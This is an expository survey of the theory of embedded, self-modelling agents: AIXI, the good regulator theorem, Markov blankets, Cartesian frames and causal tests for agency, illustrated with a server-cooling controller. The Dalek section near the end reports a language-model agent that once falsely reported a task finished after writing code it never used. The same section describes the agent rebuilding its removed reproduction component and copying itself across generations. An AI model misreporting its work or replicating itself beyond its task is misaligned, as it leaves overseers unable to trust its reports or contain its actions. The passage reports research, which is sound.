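# Self-modelling agents that represent what they depend on and what depends on them

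## What such an agent would be and what standard theory leaves out

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that takes in information and chooses actions. A self-modelling agent chooses its actions using a model of the world that includes the agent itself. A thorough model would also include whatever keeps the agent working, such as hardware, electricity, uncorrupted code and the people who maintain the agent, and whatever its work affects, such as users, other agents and later versions of the same program. Nobody has a complete formal theory of such an agent, but parts of one exist in the mathematics of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), in cybernetics and in theoretical biology.

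### The agent outside its world

The standard theory starts from a loop, which *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) divides into numbered cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$. The environment, meaning everything the agent interacts with, sends back an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, a number that scores how well things are going, and cycle $k+1$ begins. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) defines a policy as "a function that maps a history to an action", and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. The loop takes the agent itself for granted, because it treats the policy as a mathematical function and leaves out the physical machine that computes it, which can overheat.

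Hutter's AIXI, which dates from 2000, is the ideal version of this picture. AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it considers every computer program $q$ that could be producing its observations and rewards. A program $\ell(q)$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. Programs whose output contradicts the history drop out. AIXI then plans backwards from the last cycle of its life. Each complete history $h$ that could still unfold gets the score $V(h) = R(h)\,W(h)$, where $R(h)$ is the reward that AIXI would collect from now on and $W(h)$ is the combined weight of the programs that would produce $h$. The score of a shorter history follows from the scores of the histories that are one cycle longer:

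$$V(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{o,\,r} V(h\,a\,o\,r)$$

AIXI takes the action that reaches this maximum. In effect, it chooses the best next action, averages over the environment's possible responses, chooses the best action after that, and so on to the end. No real machine can carry this out. Hutter describes AIXI as only limit-computable, meaning that a program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but would never signal that it had settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that Bayesian agents of this type typically do well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses. This is a problem for AIXI because its hypotheses are all computable worlds, while AIXI itself is uncomputable.

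### The agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain what this picture omits. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her next action is a fact about that world, so it is not obvious what it means for her to compare it with actions she will not take. She is smaller than the world and cannot store a full model of it. She is made of the same material as everything around her, so events can damage or improve her, and her own parts can work against her.

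Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI dualistic, and agents like Emmy embedded. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, since nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy.

The same gap appears in a more ordinary system, a program that controls the cooling in a room of servers. It reads temperature sensors and sets the fans, and its reward falls when the room runs hot or the fans waste power. The program runs on one of the servers it cools, and when that server overheats, processor errors make the program's outputs unreliable. A clinic's booking system runs on the same servers. Engineers replace the program with a new version once a month.

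A dependency of an agent is something whose state changes how the agent computes or acts, beyond supplying it with observations. The controller's dependencies include its server, the power supply and the engineers. A temperature sensor that only sends readings is not a dependency, because a bad reading misleads the controller without changing how it computes a response to that reading. The temperature of the controller's own server is both an observation and a dependency, because the controller receives it as a reading and it also affects the processor that handles the reading.

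A dependent is a system or person whose functioning changes if the agent's behaviour changes or stops. The booking system is a dependent, and so are the clinic's staff and patients, who rely on it. Next month's controller is also a dependent if it inherits hardware that this month's controller has worn out. The server is both a dependency and a dependent, since it runs the program that keeps it cool.

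An engineer could ignore the effect of heat on the controller's hardware and treat the controller as a standard reinforcement learner, with fan settings as actions and temperatures as observations. A good learner would find that hot afternoons bring low rewards and would avoid them, which is probably enough for many practical purposes. But it could not represent one reason heat is bad, which is that heat can cause errors in its own later choices. AIXI's rule takes a "max" at every later cycle, which assumes that the agent will choose without error whatever has happened to the room by then. The real controller's next action $a$ depends on both its history $h$ and the state $x$ of its hardware, and $x$ depends in turn on earlier fan settings. A model of the controller therefore needs a probability $P(a \mid h, x)$ where the standard theory has only a policy $\pi(a \mid h)$.

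Hutter came close to this problem when he imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain. He suggested that its reward should partly track its battery level and the condition of its body, and warned that without a teacher the robot would at first run out of battery. His proposal treats battery level as a number to keep high, but the rule doesn't account for the fact that a flat battery would stop the robot from maximising reward. He also asked whether AIXI is self-aware in the technical sense of having and using a model of itself that includes aspects of its own algorithm, but left the question open.

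### What a full specification must supply

A designer who wanted to write the cooling controller down as an embedded agent would need at least the following.

1. A boundary. The agent could be the program, the program together with its server, or the whole room.
2. A self-description, which has to represent the controller's code and current state and still fit in the controller's own memory.
3. Beliefs that cover the agent's own actions. Tomorrow's temperatures depend on what the controller will do tomorrow, so it cannot predict the first without some view of the second.
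4. Failure conditions: which states of the hardware make the output wrong, which ones stop it altogether, and how likely each is under a given plan.
5. Downstream effects. If the controller slows the servers down to save them from the heat, somebody may fail to book an appointment.
6. A rule of choice that still works when the model already contains a prediction of what the agent will choose.
7. A rule for approving changes to itself, such as a retuned fan schedule or next month's version.
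8. A test by which an outside examiner could tell whether a given system really has such a model or only behaves, most of the time, as though it did.

These cannot be cleanly separated. If the designer draws the boundary around the whole room, the server becomes part of the agent instead of a dependency, so the failure conditions and the self-description both have to change. Demski and Garrabrant similarly warn that the features that distinguish Emmy from Alexei are very entangled with each other.

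### Where the pieces come from

People still cite a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, as proof that a competent agent must contain a model. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a system whose states $S$ occur with known probabilities, a regulator that responds to each state with some $R$, and an outcome $Z$ that $S$ and $R$ jointly determine. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of $Z$, a measure of how widely the outcomes scatter.

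A toy version of the cooling problem shows how the proof works. Let the load on the servers be low or high with equal probability, and let the fans run slow or fast. Slow fans at low load and fast fans at high load both give a normal temperature, slow fans at high load give a hot room, and fast fans at low load give a cold one. A controller that always matches the fans to the load gets a normal temperature every time, so the entropy of the temperature is zero. Suppose instead that the controller tosses a coin to choose the fan speed whenever the load is high. The room is then normal three quarters of the time and hot one quarter, which raises the entropy to about 0.81 bits and makes this controller worse than the one that always matches.

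Conant and Ashby generalise this step. If an optimal regulator has several possible responses to the same state, they must all lead to the same outcome, because otherwise shifting probability towards the likelier outcome would lower the entropy. The regulator may as well always use the same response to that state. So the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the system's state, which is all the theorem means by "model".

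Conant and Ashby's result is much weaker than their paper's title suggests. They acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, and call these unnecessarily complex. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), points out that their proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, so a device that merely copied its input to its output would count as a model. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition covers systems that use no internal model, so the theorem gives no evidence that agents need one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the premises are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

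Low entropy is also a strange standard of success. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* repeats an example of a thermostat that meets this standard by reliably holding a room at 350°F. Some of its readers doubted that the theorem applies to ordinary thermostats, because a thermostat measures the outcome and not the disturbance. Conant and Ashby thought the theorem covered both kinds of regulator.

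Later authors have proved better theorems. In Wentworth's own repair, a regulator receives information in two stages and must store as little as possible in between while still performing optimally. If the second stage can present a rich enough range of decision problems, the regulator has to store the equivalent of a full probability distribution over the system's state, which can fairly be called a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends a result showing that an observer can reconstruct an approximate model of the environment from the choices a sufficiently capable agent makes across many goals.

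*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) contains the version closest to the present problem. It proves that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. A doorstop qualifies, with a single belief that never changes, and the paper accepts that some models are trivial. The theorem also covers systems that regulate their own internal state, as an animal regulates its body temperature, but the model the observer attributes to them is still of their environment. None of these results helps a designer who needs the controller to represent its own processor.

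Theoretical biology begins with systems that have to keep themselves going. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that regulation requires a model, but objects that Conant and Ashby's theorem does not specify what physical organisation must hold it. That question belongs to the tradition of the biologist Robert Rosen and to the theory of autopoiesis, which concerns systems that continually produce their own parts. In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) make the related complaint that theorems like those of Virgo and colleagues assume a working regulator without explaining how it comes about.

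Horibe and Suzuki give the example of a living regulator, the bacterium *E. coli*, which responds to a rise in temperature by suppressing its respiration genes before oxygen runs low. When the usual link between heat and oxygen reverses, bacteria can evolve to weaken the response. The cooling controller would similarly need to respond to early signs that its own working conditions are about to change. But the biological ideas are hard to turn into mathematics. Virgo and colleagues call describing autopoiesis mathematically a challenge beyond the scope of their paper, though they suggest a possible first step of defining good regulation as staying within the states in which the system still exists.

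Research on embedded agency, which its founders at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute first called naturalised agency, studies how the theory of rational choice has to change once the agent is part of the world. This field is also not fully formalised, according to Pace and Noosphere89's reference entry *Embedded Agency*, which shares its title with Demski and Garrabrant's survey. Some recent work does include the agent in the model. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) defines a model of the environment, a model of the agent, and a joint model of the two together. The joint model describes the stream of actions and observations, so an overheated server would show up in it only through the actions and observations that followed.

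No one has joined these literatures into a single theory. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) compares how artificial intelligence, cybernetics, cognitive science, economics and biology model agents, and finds that each uses different mathematics. According to *Does Robust Agency Require a Self*, the active maintenance of a self is well understood in biology and economics but notably absent from discussions of machine intelligence.

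*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) is perhaps the most developed mathematical attempt at an embedded agent. It replaces the environment in AIXI's hypotheses with a "universe" that contains both agent and environment, and its agent predicts its own actions along with its observations. The paper explicitly excludes cases where the agent or the environment modifies the agent's policy. An overheating server, the first thing that can go wrong with the cooling controller, is a case of the environment modifying the policy.

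## Deciding what counts as the agent, its dependencies and its dependents

A designer has to decide where the cooling controller ends before they can list its dependencies. Some ways of drawing this boundary hide the dependencies the designer is looking for.

### Fixed channels

The simplest method is to list the agent's inputs and outputs, here temperature readings and fan settings, and count everything else as environment. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which such a list is accurate for an agent that is part of a larger world. One of its example worlds is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which each cell turns black or white at every step, depending on its own colour and the colours of its eight neighbours. An agent in this world is a group of cells, some of which hold its input, some its output and the rest its internal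 state. The boundary of the internal cells is the set of outside cells that, together with the internal cells, determine what the internal cells will become. If the boundary over some number of steps is exactly the set of input cells, the agent is equivalent to a standard reinforcement learner with a partly hidden environment.

The cooling controller fails this condition because heat reaches its processor whether or not a sensor reports it. A designer could restore the condition by adding the processor's temperature to the list of inputs, but the rule from inputs to outputs would then be the program the engineers wrote together with all its faults. By definition, every dependency causes this problem.

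Demski and Garrabrant point out that copies of the agent cause a different problem. If the same program cools two rooms and receives the same readings in both, the two copies will choose the same fan speed. The designer then has to decide whether the controller is choosing for one room or for both.

### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket replaces the designer's list with a statistical test. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), which presents algorithms for finding such boundaries in data, defines the blanket of a set of variables $Z$ as the smallest set $B$ that makes $Z$ independent of all the remaining variables $R$:

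$$P(Z \mid B, R) = P(Z \mid B)$$

Anyone who knows the values in $B$, the Markov blanket of $Z$, learns nothing more about $Z$ from the remaining variables. In a causal graph, where arrows run from causes to effects, the blanket contains the direct causes of $Z$, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

The free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience about how living systems maintain themselves, uses Markov blankets to mark the boundary between an organism and its surroundings. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2021), Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues object that this confuses a tool for statistical inference with a physical boundary. They call the statistical tool a "Pearl blanket", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the supposed physical boundary a "Friston blanket", after the neuroscientist Karl Friston. They argue that the success of the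 mathematics alone cannot show that Friston blankets exist.

In the knee-jerk reflex, for example, a doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can both activate the same neurons in the spine. The hammer is therefore another cause of one of the command's effects. This puts it in the command's Markov blanket, even though it isn't part of the patient.

The same thing happens in the server room if the engineers have a manual switch for the fans. Suppose the fans run fast whenever the controller or the switch is set to high, and each is set to high half the time, independently. If the fans are running fast, the probability that the controller is set to high is 2/3. That probability rises to 1 if we learn that the switch is not set to high, and falls to 1/2 if we learn that it is. The switch gives information about the controller beyond what the fan speed gives, so it belongs to the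 controller's blanket even if it has no effect on the controller.

Bruineberg and colleagues also argue that the location of a blanket depends on modelling choices. In one simulation, Friston looked for blankets in a soup of interacting particles, but counted only the electrochemical forces between them, not the mechanical ones. A different threshold for what counts as a connection would also have changed the result. A physical barrier need not be a statistical one. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) gives the example of osmosis, in which water passes through a membrane until the concentrations on the two sides equalise, so the two sides become correlated although the membrane is still there.

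Defenders of the Markov blanket approach have softened it. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) reply in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* that there is a continuum between treating blankets as useful descriptions and treating them as real boundaries. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) describes "soft blankets" and an index of how far a system is from having a perfect one, which a designer could report for a proposed boundary. But even a perfect blanket would not separate the controller's dependencies from its observations, because the server's heat and the sensor's reading both act on the controller directly and so both belong to the blanket.

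### Cartesian frames

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) offers a way to move the boundary between agent and environment and track what changes. A Cartesian frame consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world $a \cdot e$ to each pair of options $(a, e)$. It can be written as a table whose rows are the agent's options and whose columns are the environment's.

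Suppose the program can command the fans to run slowly or quickly, the load is low or high, and a faulty server reverses every command. If the agent is the program together with its server, the frame is as follows.

| Program and server | Low load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, sound | normal | hot |
| Slow, faulty | cold | normal |
| Fast, sound | cold | normal |
| Fast, faulty | normal | hot |

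The designer can move the server into the environment, an operation Garrabrant and colleagues call externalising. The table changes shape but keeps the same eight outcomes.

| Program alone | Low load, sound | Low load, faulty | High load, sound | High load, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | normal | cold | hot | normal |
| Fast | cold | normal | normal | hot |

The program is now a "multiplicative subagent" of the larger agent, as a player is a subagent of a team. Internalising is the reverse operation.

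The theory treats options with identical outcomes as the same option. In the first table, "slow, sound" matches "fast, faulty", and "slow, faulty" matches "fast, sound". Merging each pair leaves two rows, the same two as for a controller whose server never fails. The fault disappears because a frame lets its agent choose freely among its options, and the server's condition was part of each option. The second table has no duplicate rows or columns, so the fault remains visible.

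This suggests that a designer who wants to represent hardware failure should leave the hardware outside the boundary. Alternatively, the designer could use more detailed worlds that record the server's condition as well as the temperature, which would make all four rows of the first table different. In either case, the frame shows only that a fault is possible. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities for future work.

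### A causal test for agents

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to find agents by experiment. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. To make this testable, they pair every variable in a causal graph with a second variable, its mechanism, which sets how the first depends on its causes. An experimenter can intervene on a mechanism as on any other variable.

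Their simplest case is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. The mouse chooses left or right and ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$ if it goes right, and 0.3 if it goes left. If the experimenter changes the cheese's mechanism so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, the two figures swap. A mouse that has had time to learn about the change will go left, so its decision rule responds to the change in the cheese's mechanism. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

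The experimenter finds the arrows between variables by fixing all but two, changing one of those two, and checking whether the other responds. Kenton and colleagues call this the leave-one-out strategy. Further experiments cut a variable off from its effects. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, a mouse that was choosing for the sake of cheese stops responding to changes in the cheese's location. They prove that the whole procedure recovers the correct graph of decisions and goals, assuming, among other things, that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can set the mechanism of every variable.

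Under this test, an existing thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if somebody rewired its heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same is true of most trained reinforcement learners, because their policies no longer change after training. If the cooling controller's policy is fixed between updates, the controller is not an agent during that time, but the controller together with the engineers who retune it every month may be one. The engineers would then be part of the agent instead of a dependency.

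The test's result also depends on which variables the graph includes. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learner in which one component chooses actions and another predicts their rewards. A detailed graph of this system contains two agents, and a coarser graph contains one. They accept that what counts as a decision or a goal is relative to the choice of variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. It finds that the test does not detect an agent in a graph that has the same causal structure as the mouse example but no mechanism variables.

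### Dependencies and dependents as the results of interventions

Kenton and colleagues do not define dependencies, but their method of changing one thing while holding others fixed suggests a definition. The version given here is new and does not appear in any of the works discussed above.

The designer first fixes a boundary, in this case around the program alone. Let $h$ be the history of observations and actions that the program receives, $a$ its next output, and $x$ and $x'$ two states of something outside the boundary, $X$. Let $c$ be a setting of any other outside variables that the examiner wants to hold fixed. Then $X$ is a dependency if, for some choice of these,

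$$P(a \mid do(h, c, x)) \neq P(a \mid do(h, c, x'))$$

The symbol $do$ means that the examiner sets the values by intervention rather than observing them. An engineer could feed the same log of sensor readings to the program on a cool server and on a hot one. If the fan commands differ, the server's temperature is a dependency. A wall sensor still does not count, because the engineer has fixed its readings.

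The setting $c$ is there to account for backups. If the building has a generator, cutting the mains supply may change nothing, even though the controller depends on the mains. Cutting the mains while holding the generator off reveals this dependence.

For a dependent, the designer has to choose a measure $f_Y$ of how well $Y$ functions, such as the share of booking requests that the booking system answers in time. Then $Y$ is a dependent if, for some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

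$$P(f_Y \mid do(\pi)) \neq P(f_Y \mid do(\pi'))$$

One of the two policies can be to do nothing, which covers the case where the controller stops. The choice of measure greatly affects what counts as a dependent. A new policy changes the wall sensor's readings but not their accuracy, so the sensor is not a dependent if the measure is accuracy. If any change in $Y$ counted, every object in the room that warms up would be a dependent.

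A simple causal graph of the server room has these arrows:

- The fan command, the load and the power supply affect the server's temperature.
- The server's temperature affects the sensor reading, and through it the next fan command.
- The server's temperature also affects the rate of processor errors, which change the next fan command by a separate route.
- Temperature and power affect the booking system, which affects the patients' appointments.
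- Bookings add to the load.
- The engineers determine which version of the program runs.

Applying the two definitions to this graph gives the following results.

| | Dependency of the program? | Dependent of the program? |
|---|---|---|
| Wall sensor | No, its whole effect passes through the readings | No, its accuracy stays the same |
| Server | Yes, heat causes errors even with the same readings | Yes, bad fan settings overheat it |
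| Power supply | Yes, the program stops without it | Only if the fans can overload it |
| Engineers | Yes, from the next update onwards | Yes, if faults add to their work |
| Booking system | Yes, heavy use heats the server | Yes, it slows down or fails in the heat |
| Patients | Yes, very weakly, because their bookings add load | Yes, they may miss appointments |

Most of the entries are both dependencies and dependents. The two relations are consistent because they hold at different times. The server's temperature at noon affects the fan command at noon, which affects the temperature a few minutes later. If the graph has a separate variable for each moment, no arrow leads back in time and the loop disappears. Any list that ignores time still contains the loop. Theoretical biologists call loops of this kind organisational closure and treat them as a defining feature of living things.

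The results also vary with the level of description. A two-minute spike in temperature can cause processor errors but barely change the daily average, so a graph that records only the average might show almost no dependency on heat. A graph with a single variable for the whole room could not separate the controller from its dependencies. Kenton and colleagues advise including only variables that somebody knows how to measure and set, which rules out some bad graphs but leaves many to choose from.

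### Where to stop

The patients' place in the table shows how far the first definition reaches. The server depends on the power supply, which depends on the grid, which depends on power stations, and the server's chips came from a factory that has its own suppliers. The dependents spread just as widely, since a patient who misses an appointment may also miss work. Following every chain to its end (taking the transitive closure) would include a large part of the economy, so a designer needs a rule for where to stop.

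One rule is to drop anything whose effect on the controller is small. The size of $X$'s effect is the most that a change in $X$ can alter the probability of any outcome for the controller. If $X$ acts on the controller only through some $M$, its effect is at most the product of $X$'s effect on $M$ and $M$'s effect on the controller, so effects tend to shrink along a chain. Suppose that a grid failure cuts power to the room with probability 0.1, because the generator usually starts, and that a fault at a substation brings down the grid with probability 0.2. The grid then has an effect of 0.1 on whether the controller stops, and the substation has an effect of 0.02. A designer with a threshold of 0.05 keeps the grid and drops the substation. The rule's weakness is that small effects add up. If each of a hundred parts would stop the controller with probability 0.005 when it fails, the rule drops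 them all, but a flood that disabled every one of them would stop the controller with probability about 0.39.

Another rule is to look only a fixed time ahead, which can greatly reduce the number of dependencies. In the Game of Life, a cell's colour one step from now depends on 8 other cells, and its colour two steps from now depends on 24. For $k$ steps the number is $(2k+1)^2 - 1$, or 440 for ten steps. Lewandowski and colleagues note that boundaries typically grow with the horizon. Over the next minute the controller depends on little more than its server and power supply, while the engineers matter within a month and the chip factory matters only when somebody replaces the hardware. A time limit is easy to state and check, but it leaves out slow damage. With a limit of a week, next month's controller would usually not count as a dependent, even if this month's controller was badly wearing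 out the hardware.

A third possibility is to weigh the benefit of modelling something against the memory needed to represent it. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the size of an embedded agent's internal state limits its capacity, which it can use either for more complex behaviour or to make that behaviour more predictable. If the controller uses memory to model the grid, it cannot use that memory to improve its model of the room. Suppose that the power supply dips one day in a hundred, that the controller loses 50 units of reward each time, and that it could avoid half the loss by anticipating the dip. Modelling dips is then worth $0.01 \times 50 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ units a day, which the designer can compare with the value of other uses of the memory. Modelling the chip factory has no value, because the controller can do nothing about it.

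This is probably the best of the three rules for dependencies, although the designer has to know how the controller will use the information before deciding what to include. It is a poor rule for dependents. If the controller's reward covers only temperature and fan power, modelling the patients would not increase its reward, so the rule would leave them out however much the controller harmed them. For dependents, a threshold on the size of the effect, with a long time limit, seems safer.

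### An agent with no boundary

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, do without a boundary. They start from an agent that proposes its own next policy and an environment that decides what the next policy will actually be. Then they let the environment carry out the agent's computation as well. Let $\pi_t$ be the agent's code and memory at step $t$, and $\rho$ the probability that the world produces this state after the earlier ones. The value of a history is

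$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

where $u$ scores the history so far and $\gamma_t$ sets how much step $t$ counts. The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$, within some limit on its length, that has the highest value. Unlike AIXI's rule, the equation has no "max" at later steps. The only real choice is the programmers' choice of $\pi_1$, and after that the world runs on. An overheating server fits in easily, because $\rho$ can give a high probability to damaged versions of the program.

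Orseau and Ring give the example of an agent in the Game of Life that scores 1 for every step in which a certain pattern of cells, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the initial cells have to develop in a way that protects it. The agent may drift away from the cells where it began, and Orseau and Ring say that its boundary with the environment may soon blur or disappear. They allow $\pi_t$ to cover the entire environment after the first step. They leave open where the agent ends and what it would mean for the agent to die.

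Giving up the boundary has drawbacks. Orseau and Ring point out that once the environment contains the agent's code, no reinforcement learner can do as well as every other in all environments, because for any program, some environment always gives it zero reward and every other program the maximum. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the framework makes no assumption about how the agent observes its environment, and so gives no method for calculating $\rho$. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the framework seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

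The equation could in principle rank complete programs for the cooling controller by how well the room would fare under each, but it would not identify which parts of the room a program depends on. To test for a dependency, the designer has to hold the program's observations fixed, which requires separating them from everything else that affects the program.

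## Storing a description of oneself

If the cooling controller's model of the server room were complete, it would include the controller. The controller contains the model, so the model would have to include a copy of itself, which would have to include another copy, and so on. Demski and Garrabrant write that an agent that modelled the world in every detail would need a self-model as big as the whole agent.

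A designer can avoid much of this regress by asking for less. People often confuse three things a designer could ask the controller to do: store its own source code, simulate every step of its own run, or predict its next output by any method, such as whether it will run the fans slowly or quickly. A programmer can always give a program its own source code. But no program can simulate its whole run step by step while also doing something else, and no method of prediction works for every program.

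### Holding one's own source code

These two lines of Python print their own text exactly when run. They do so without quoting all of it, which would be impossible because the quotation would make the program longer, and the longer program would need a longer quotation.

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template in which `%r` marks a gap. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. (The symbols `\n` and `%%` stand for a line break and a single per cent sign.) The template contains only a gap where a copy of itself will go. The program uses the template both as the pattern to fill in and as the text that goes into the gap.

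The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version of this in 1938. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, state it as follows. Let $\varphi_e$ be the function that program $e$ computes, and let $f$ be any computable rule that turns every program into some program. Then there is a program $e$ for which

$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}$$

so $e$ behaves exactly like the result of applying $f$ to its own text. The proof that Yanofsky gives in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* amounts to this:

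1. For any program $m$, let $D(m)$ be the program that runs $m$ on the text of $m$, treats the output as a program $y$, and then runs $f(y)$.
2. Let $t$ be a program that takes the text of $m$ and outputs the text of $D(m)$ without running it.
3. Let $e$ be $D(t)$. By the definition of $D$, $e$ begins by running $t$ on the text of $t$, which outputs $D(t)$. That is the text of $e$.
4. The program $e$ now has its own text, and it goes on to run $f(e)$.

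Suppose the designer wants the controller to measure the length of its own code before each monthly update. Let $f(x)$ be a program that cools the room as usual and also stores the text $x$ and measures its length. The theorem then gives a controller that cools the room and measures the length of its own code. In practice, the controller could read its own file from the disk, but the theorem shows that it doesn't need the file and that a program can contain its own description without contradiction.

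But source code is only part of what the designer wants. A copy of the controller on a cool server has the same code as a copy on an overheating one. The code does not record what is currently in the controller's memory or whether its processor is working properly.

### A description that does not contain itself

In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann faced the same regress when he asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. The machine needs a description to build from, and the copy needs a description too, so it seems that the description has to describe itself. Xie (2026), in *Dalek*, writes von Neumann's solution as

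$$E = (A + B + C + D) + G$$

The machine $E$ has four working parts and a description $G$. The constructor $A$ builds whatever a description specifies. The copier $B$ duplicates a description without interpreting it. The controller $C$ has $A$ build a new machine from $G$, then has $B$ copy $G$ and insert the copy, and finally starts the new machine. The payload $D$ can be any other machinery and plays no part in the copying.

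$G$ describes $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, but not $G$ itself. The new machine still gets a description because $B$ copies $G$. The original machine uses $G$ once as instructions and once as material to copy, as the Python program does with its template.

Von Neumann assumed that the description does not change while $B$ copies it, which is why the machine copies a description and not its own moving parts. He also assumed that the surroundings supply components, energy and motion. Neither assumption is safe for the cooling controller, because its working memory changes while it reads that memory, and it cannot assume it will have enough power and cool air.

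### Dalek, a language-model agent with a description of its parts

Xie built Dalek by applying von Neumann's design to an agent based on a large language model, a program trained on text to write text and code. Most such agents use separate scripts to install, restart and copy what the model writes, but in Dalek these operations are part of the agent. Its description $G$ lists its components in text, including the ones that construct, copy and control. Its payload $D$ is a language model and a compiler that tests the model's code.

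Dalek also keeps a permanent log, $H$, of messages and of changes to its components. The agent can replay the log to find which components it has and, after damage, compare them with those specified in $G$. A copy inherits $G$ but starts with an empty log. This lets Xie define an individual as the pair $(G, H)$, which distinguishes two machines with identical descriptions.

Xie sets four obligations for an agent of this kind.

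- It needs a host boundary. Every mechanism that can affect a claimed property must belong either to the agent or to a declared list of what the host computer supplies.
- It needs a construction language, a finite set of parts and rules that generates every permitted form of the agent.
- It needs admissible transitions. The designer specifies the starting form and every operation that can change it, and each operation must lead to another permitted form.
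- It needs rule heredity, which means that the rules for producing a successor are themselves in the description, where the agent can change them and pass them on.

The host has to run programs, store files, and send and receive data over a network. This explicit list of dependencies covers services but leaves out the conditions that keep them working, such as the temperature at which a processor runs programs correctly. If the host fails to do what the list requires, Xie's definitions no longer apply, so an overheating server falls outside the theory. The description also leaves out most of the language model. $G$ contains the instructions for calling the model over the network, but not its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes.

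In one experiment Xie asked the agent to write "hello" into a file and read it back, although it had no component for handling files. The model wrote one, which passed its tests on the third attempt, and the agent installed and used it. A copy of the agent then had the same component, byte for byte. In an earlier run, the model had written single-use code, never called it, and reported that it had finished. Xie fixed this by changing the model's instructions.

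In a harder test, Xie removed the component that controls reproduction, so the agent could no longer copy itself. Xie gave the model a specification of the missing component but not the old code, and in about four minutes the agent had a working replacement. The agent used the replacement to reproduce, and then its offspring did too. In another experiment, without a live model, Xie altered the copying process so that offspring received a slightly different runtime, the program that drives all the components. The offspring and a grandchild ran on the new version while the parent kept the old one.

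The experiments show that each mechanism can work, but not how often, since Xie ran each live-model experiment only once. The tasks, specifications and diagnoses all came from outside. When Xie shut down one of three linked agents, a neighbour failed to restart it because the restart code the model had written contained a mistake, and the agents needed an outside diagnosis before they could fix it. Xie also describes a failure that a good self-description does not prevent. If a message crashes the runtime, it stays in the log, so the agent reads it again after each restart and crashes again.

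Dalek's description is therefore a parts list that the agent can use for copying and repair. None of the experiments tested whether the agent could use the list to predict its own behaviour.

### Simulating oneself in full

A program that has its own source code can start to simulate itself. Suppose the controller's whole run takes $N$ steps, and $w$ of them go to other work, such as reading sensors. Simulating the run one step at a time takes at least $N$ steps, so

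$$N \geq N + w$$

This is impossible if $N$ is finite and $w$ is more than zero. The controller would start a simulation, which would start another simulation, and none of them would finish. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the same loop arises when two agents each try to simulate the other.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the loop with a time limit. They apply Kleene's theorem to a rule $f_T$ that simulates any program for at most $T$ steps, which gives a program that simulates the first $T$ steps of its own run. They conjecture that an AI system needs some ability of this kind to keep improving itself without human help, and they conclude that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", possibly because the models have incomplete access to themselves. The conjecture may be right, but it does not follow from the construction, which, as they acknowledge, shows only that self-simulation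 with a time limit is possible.

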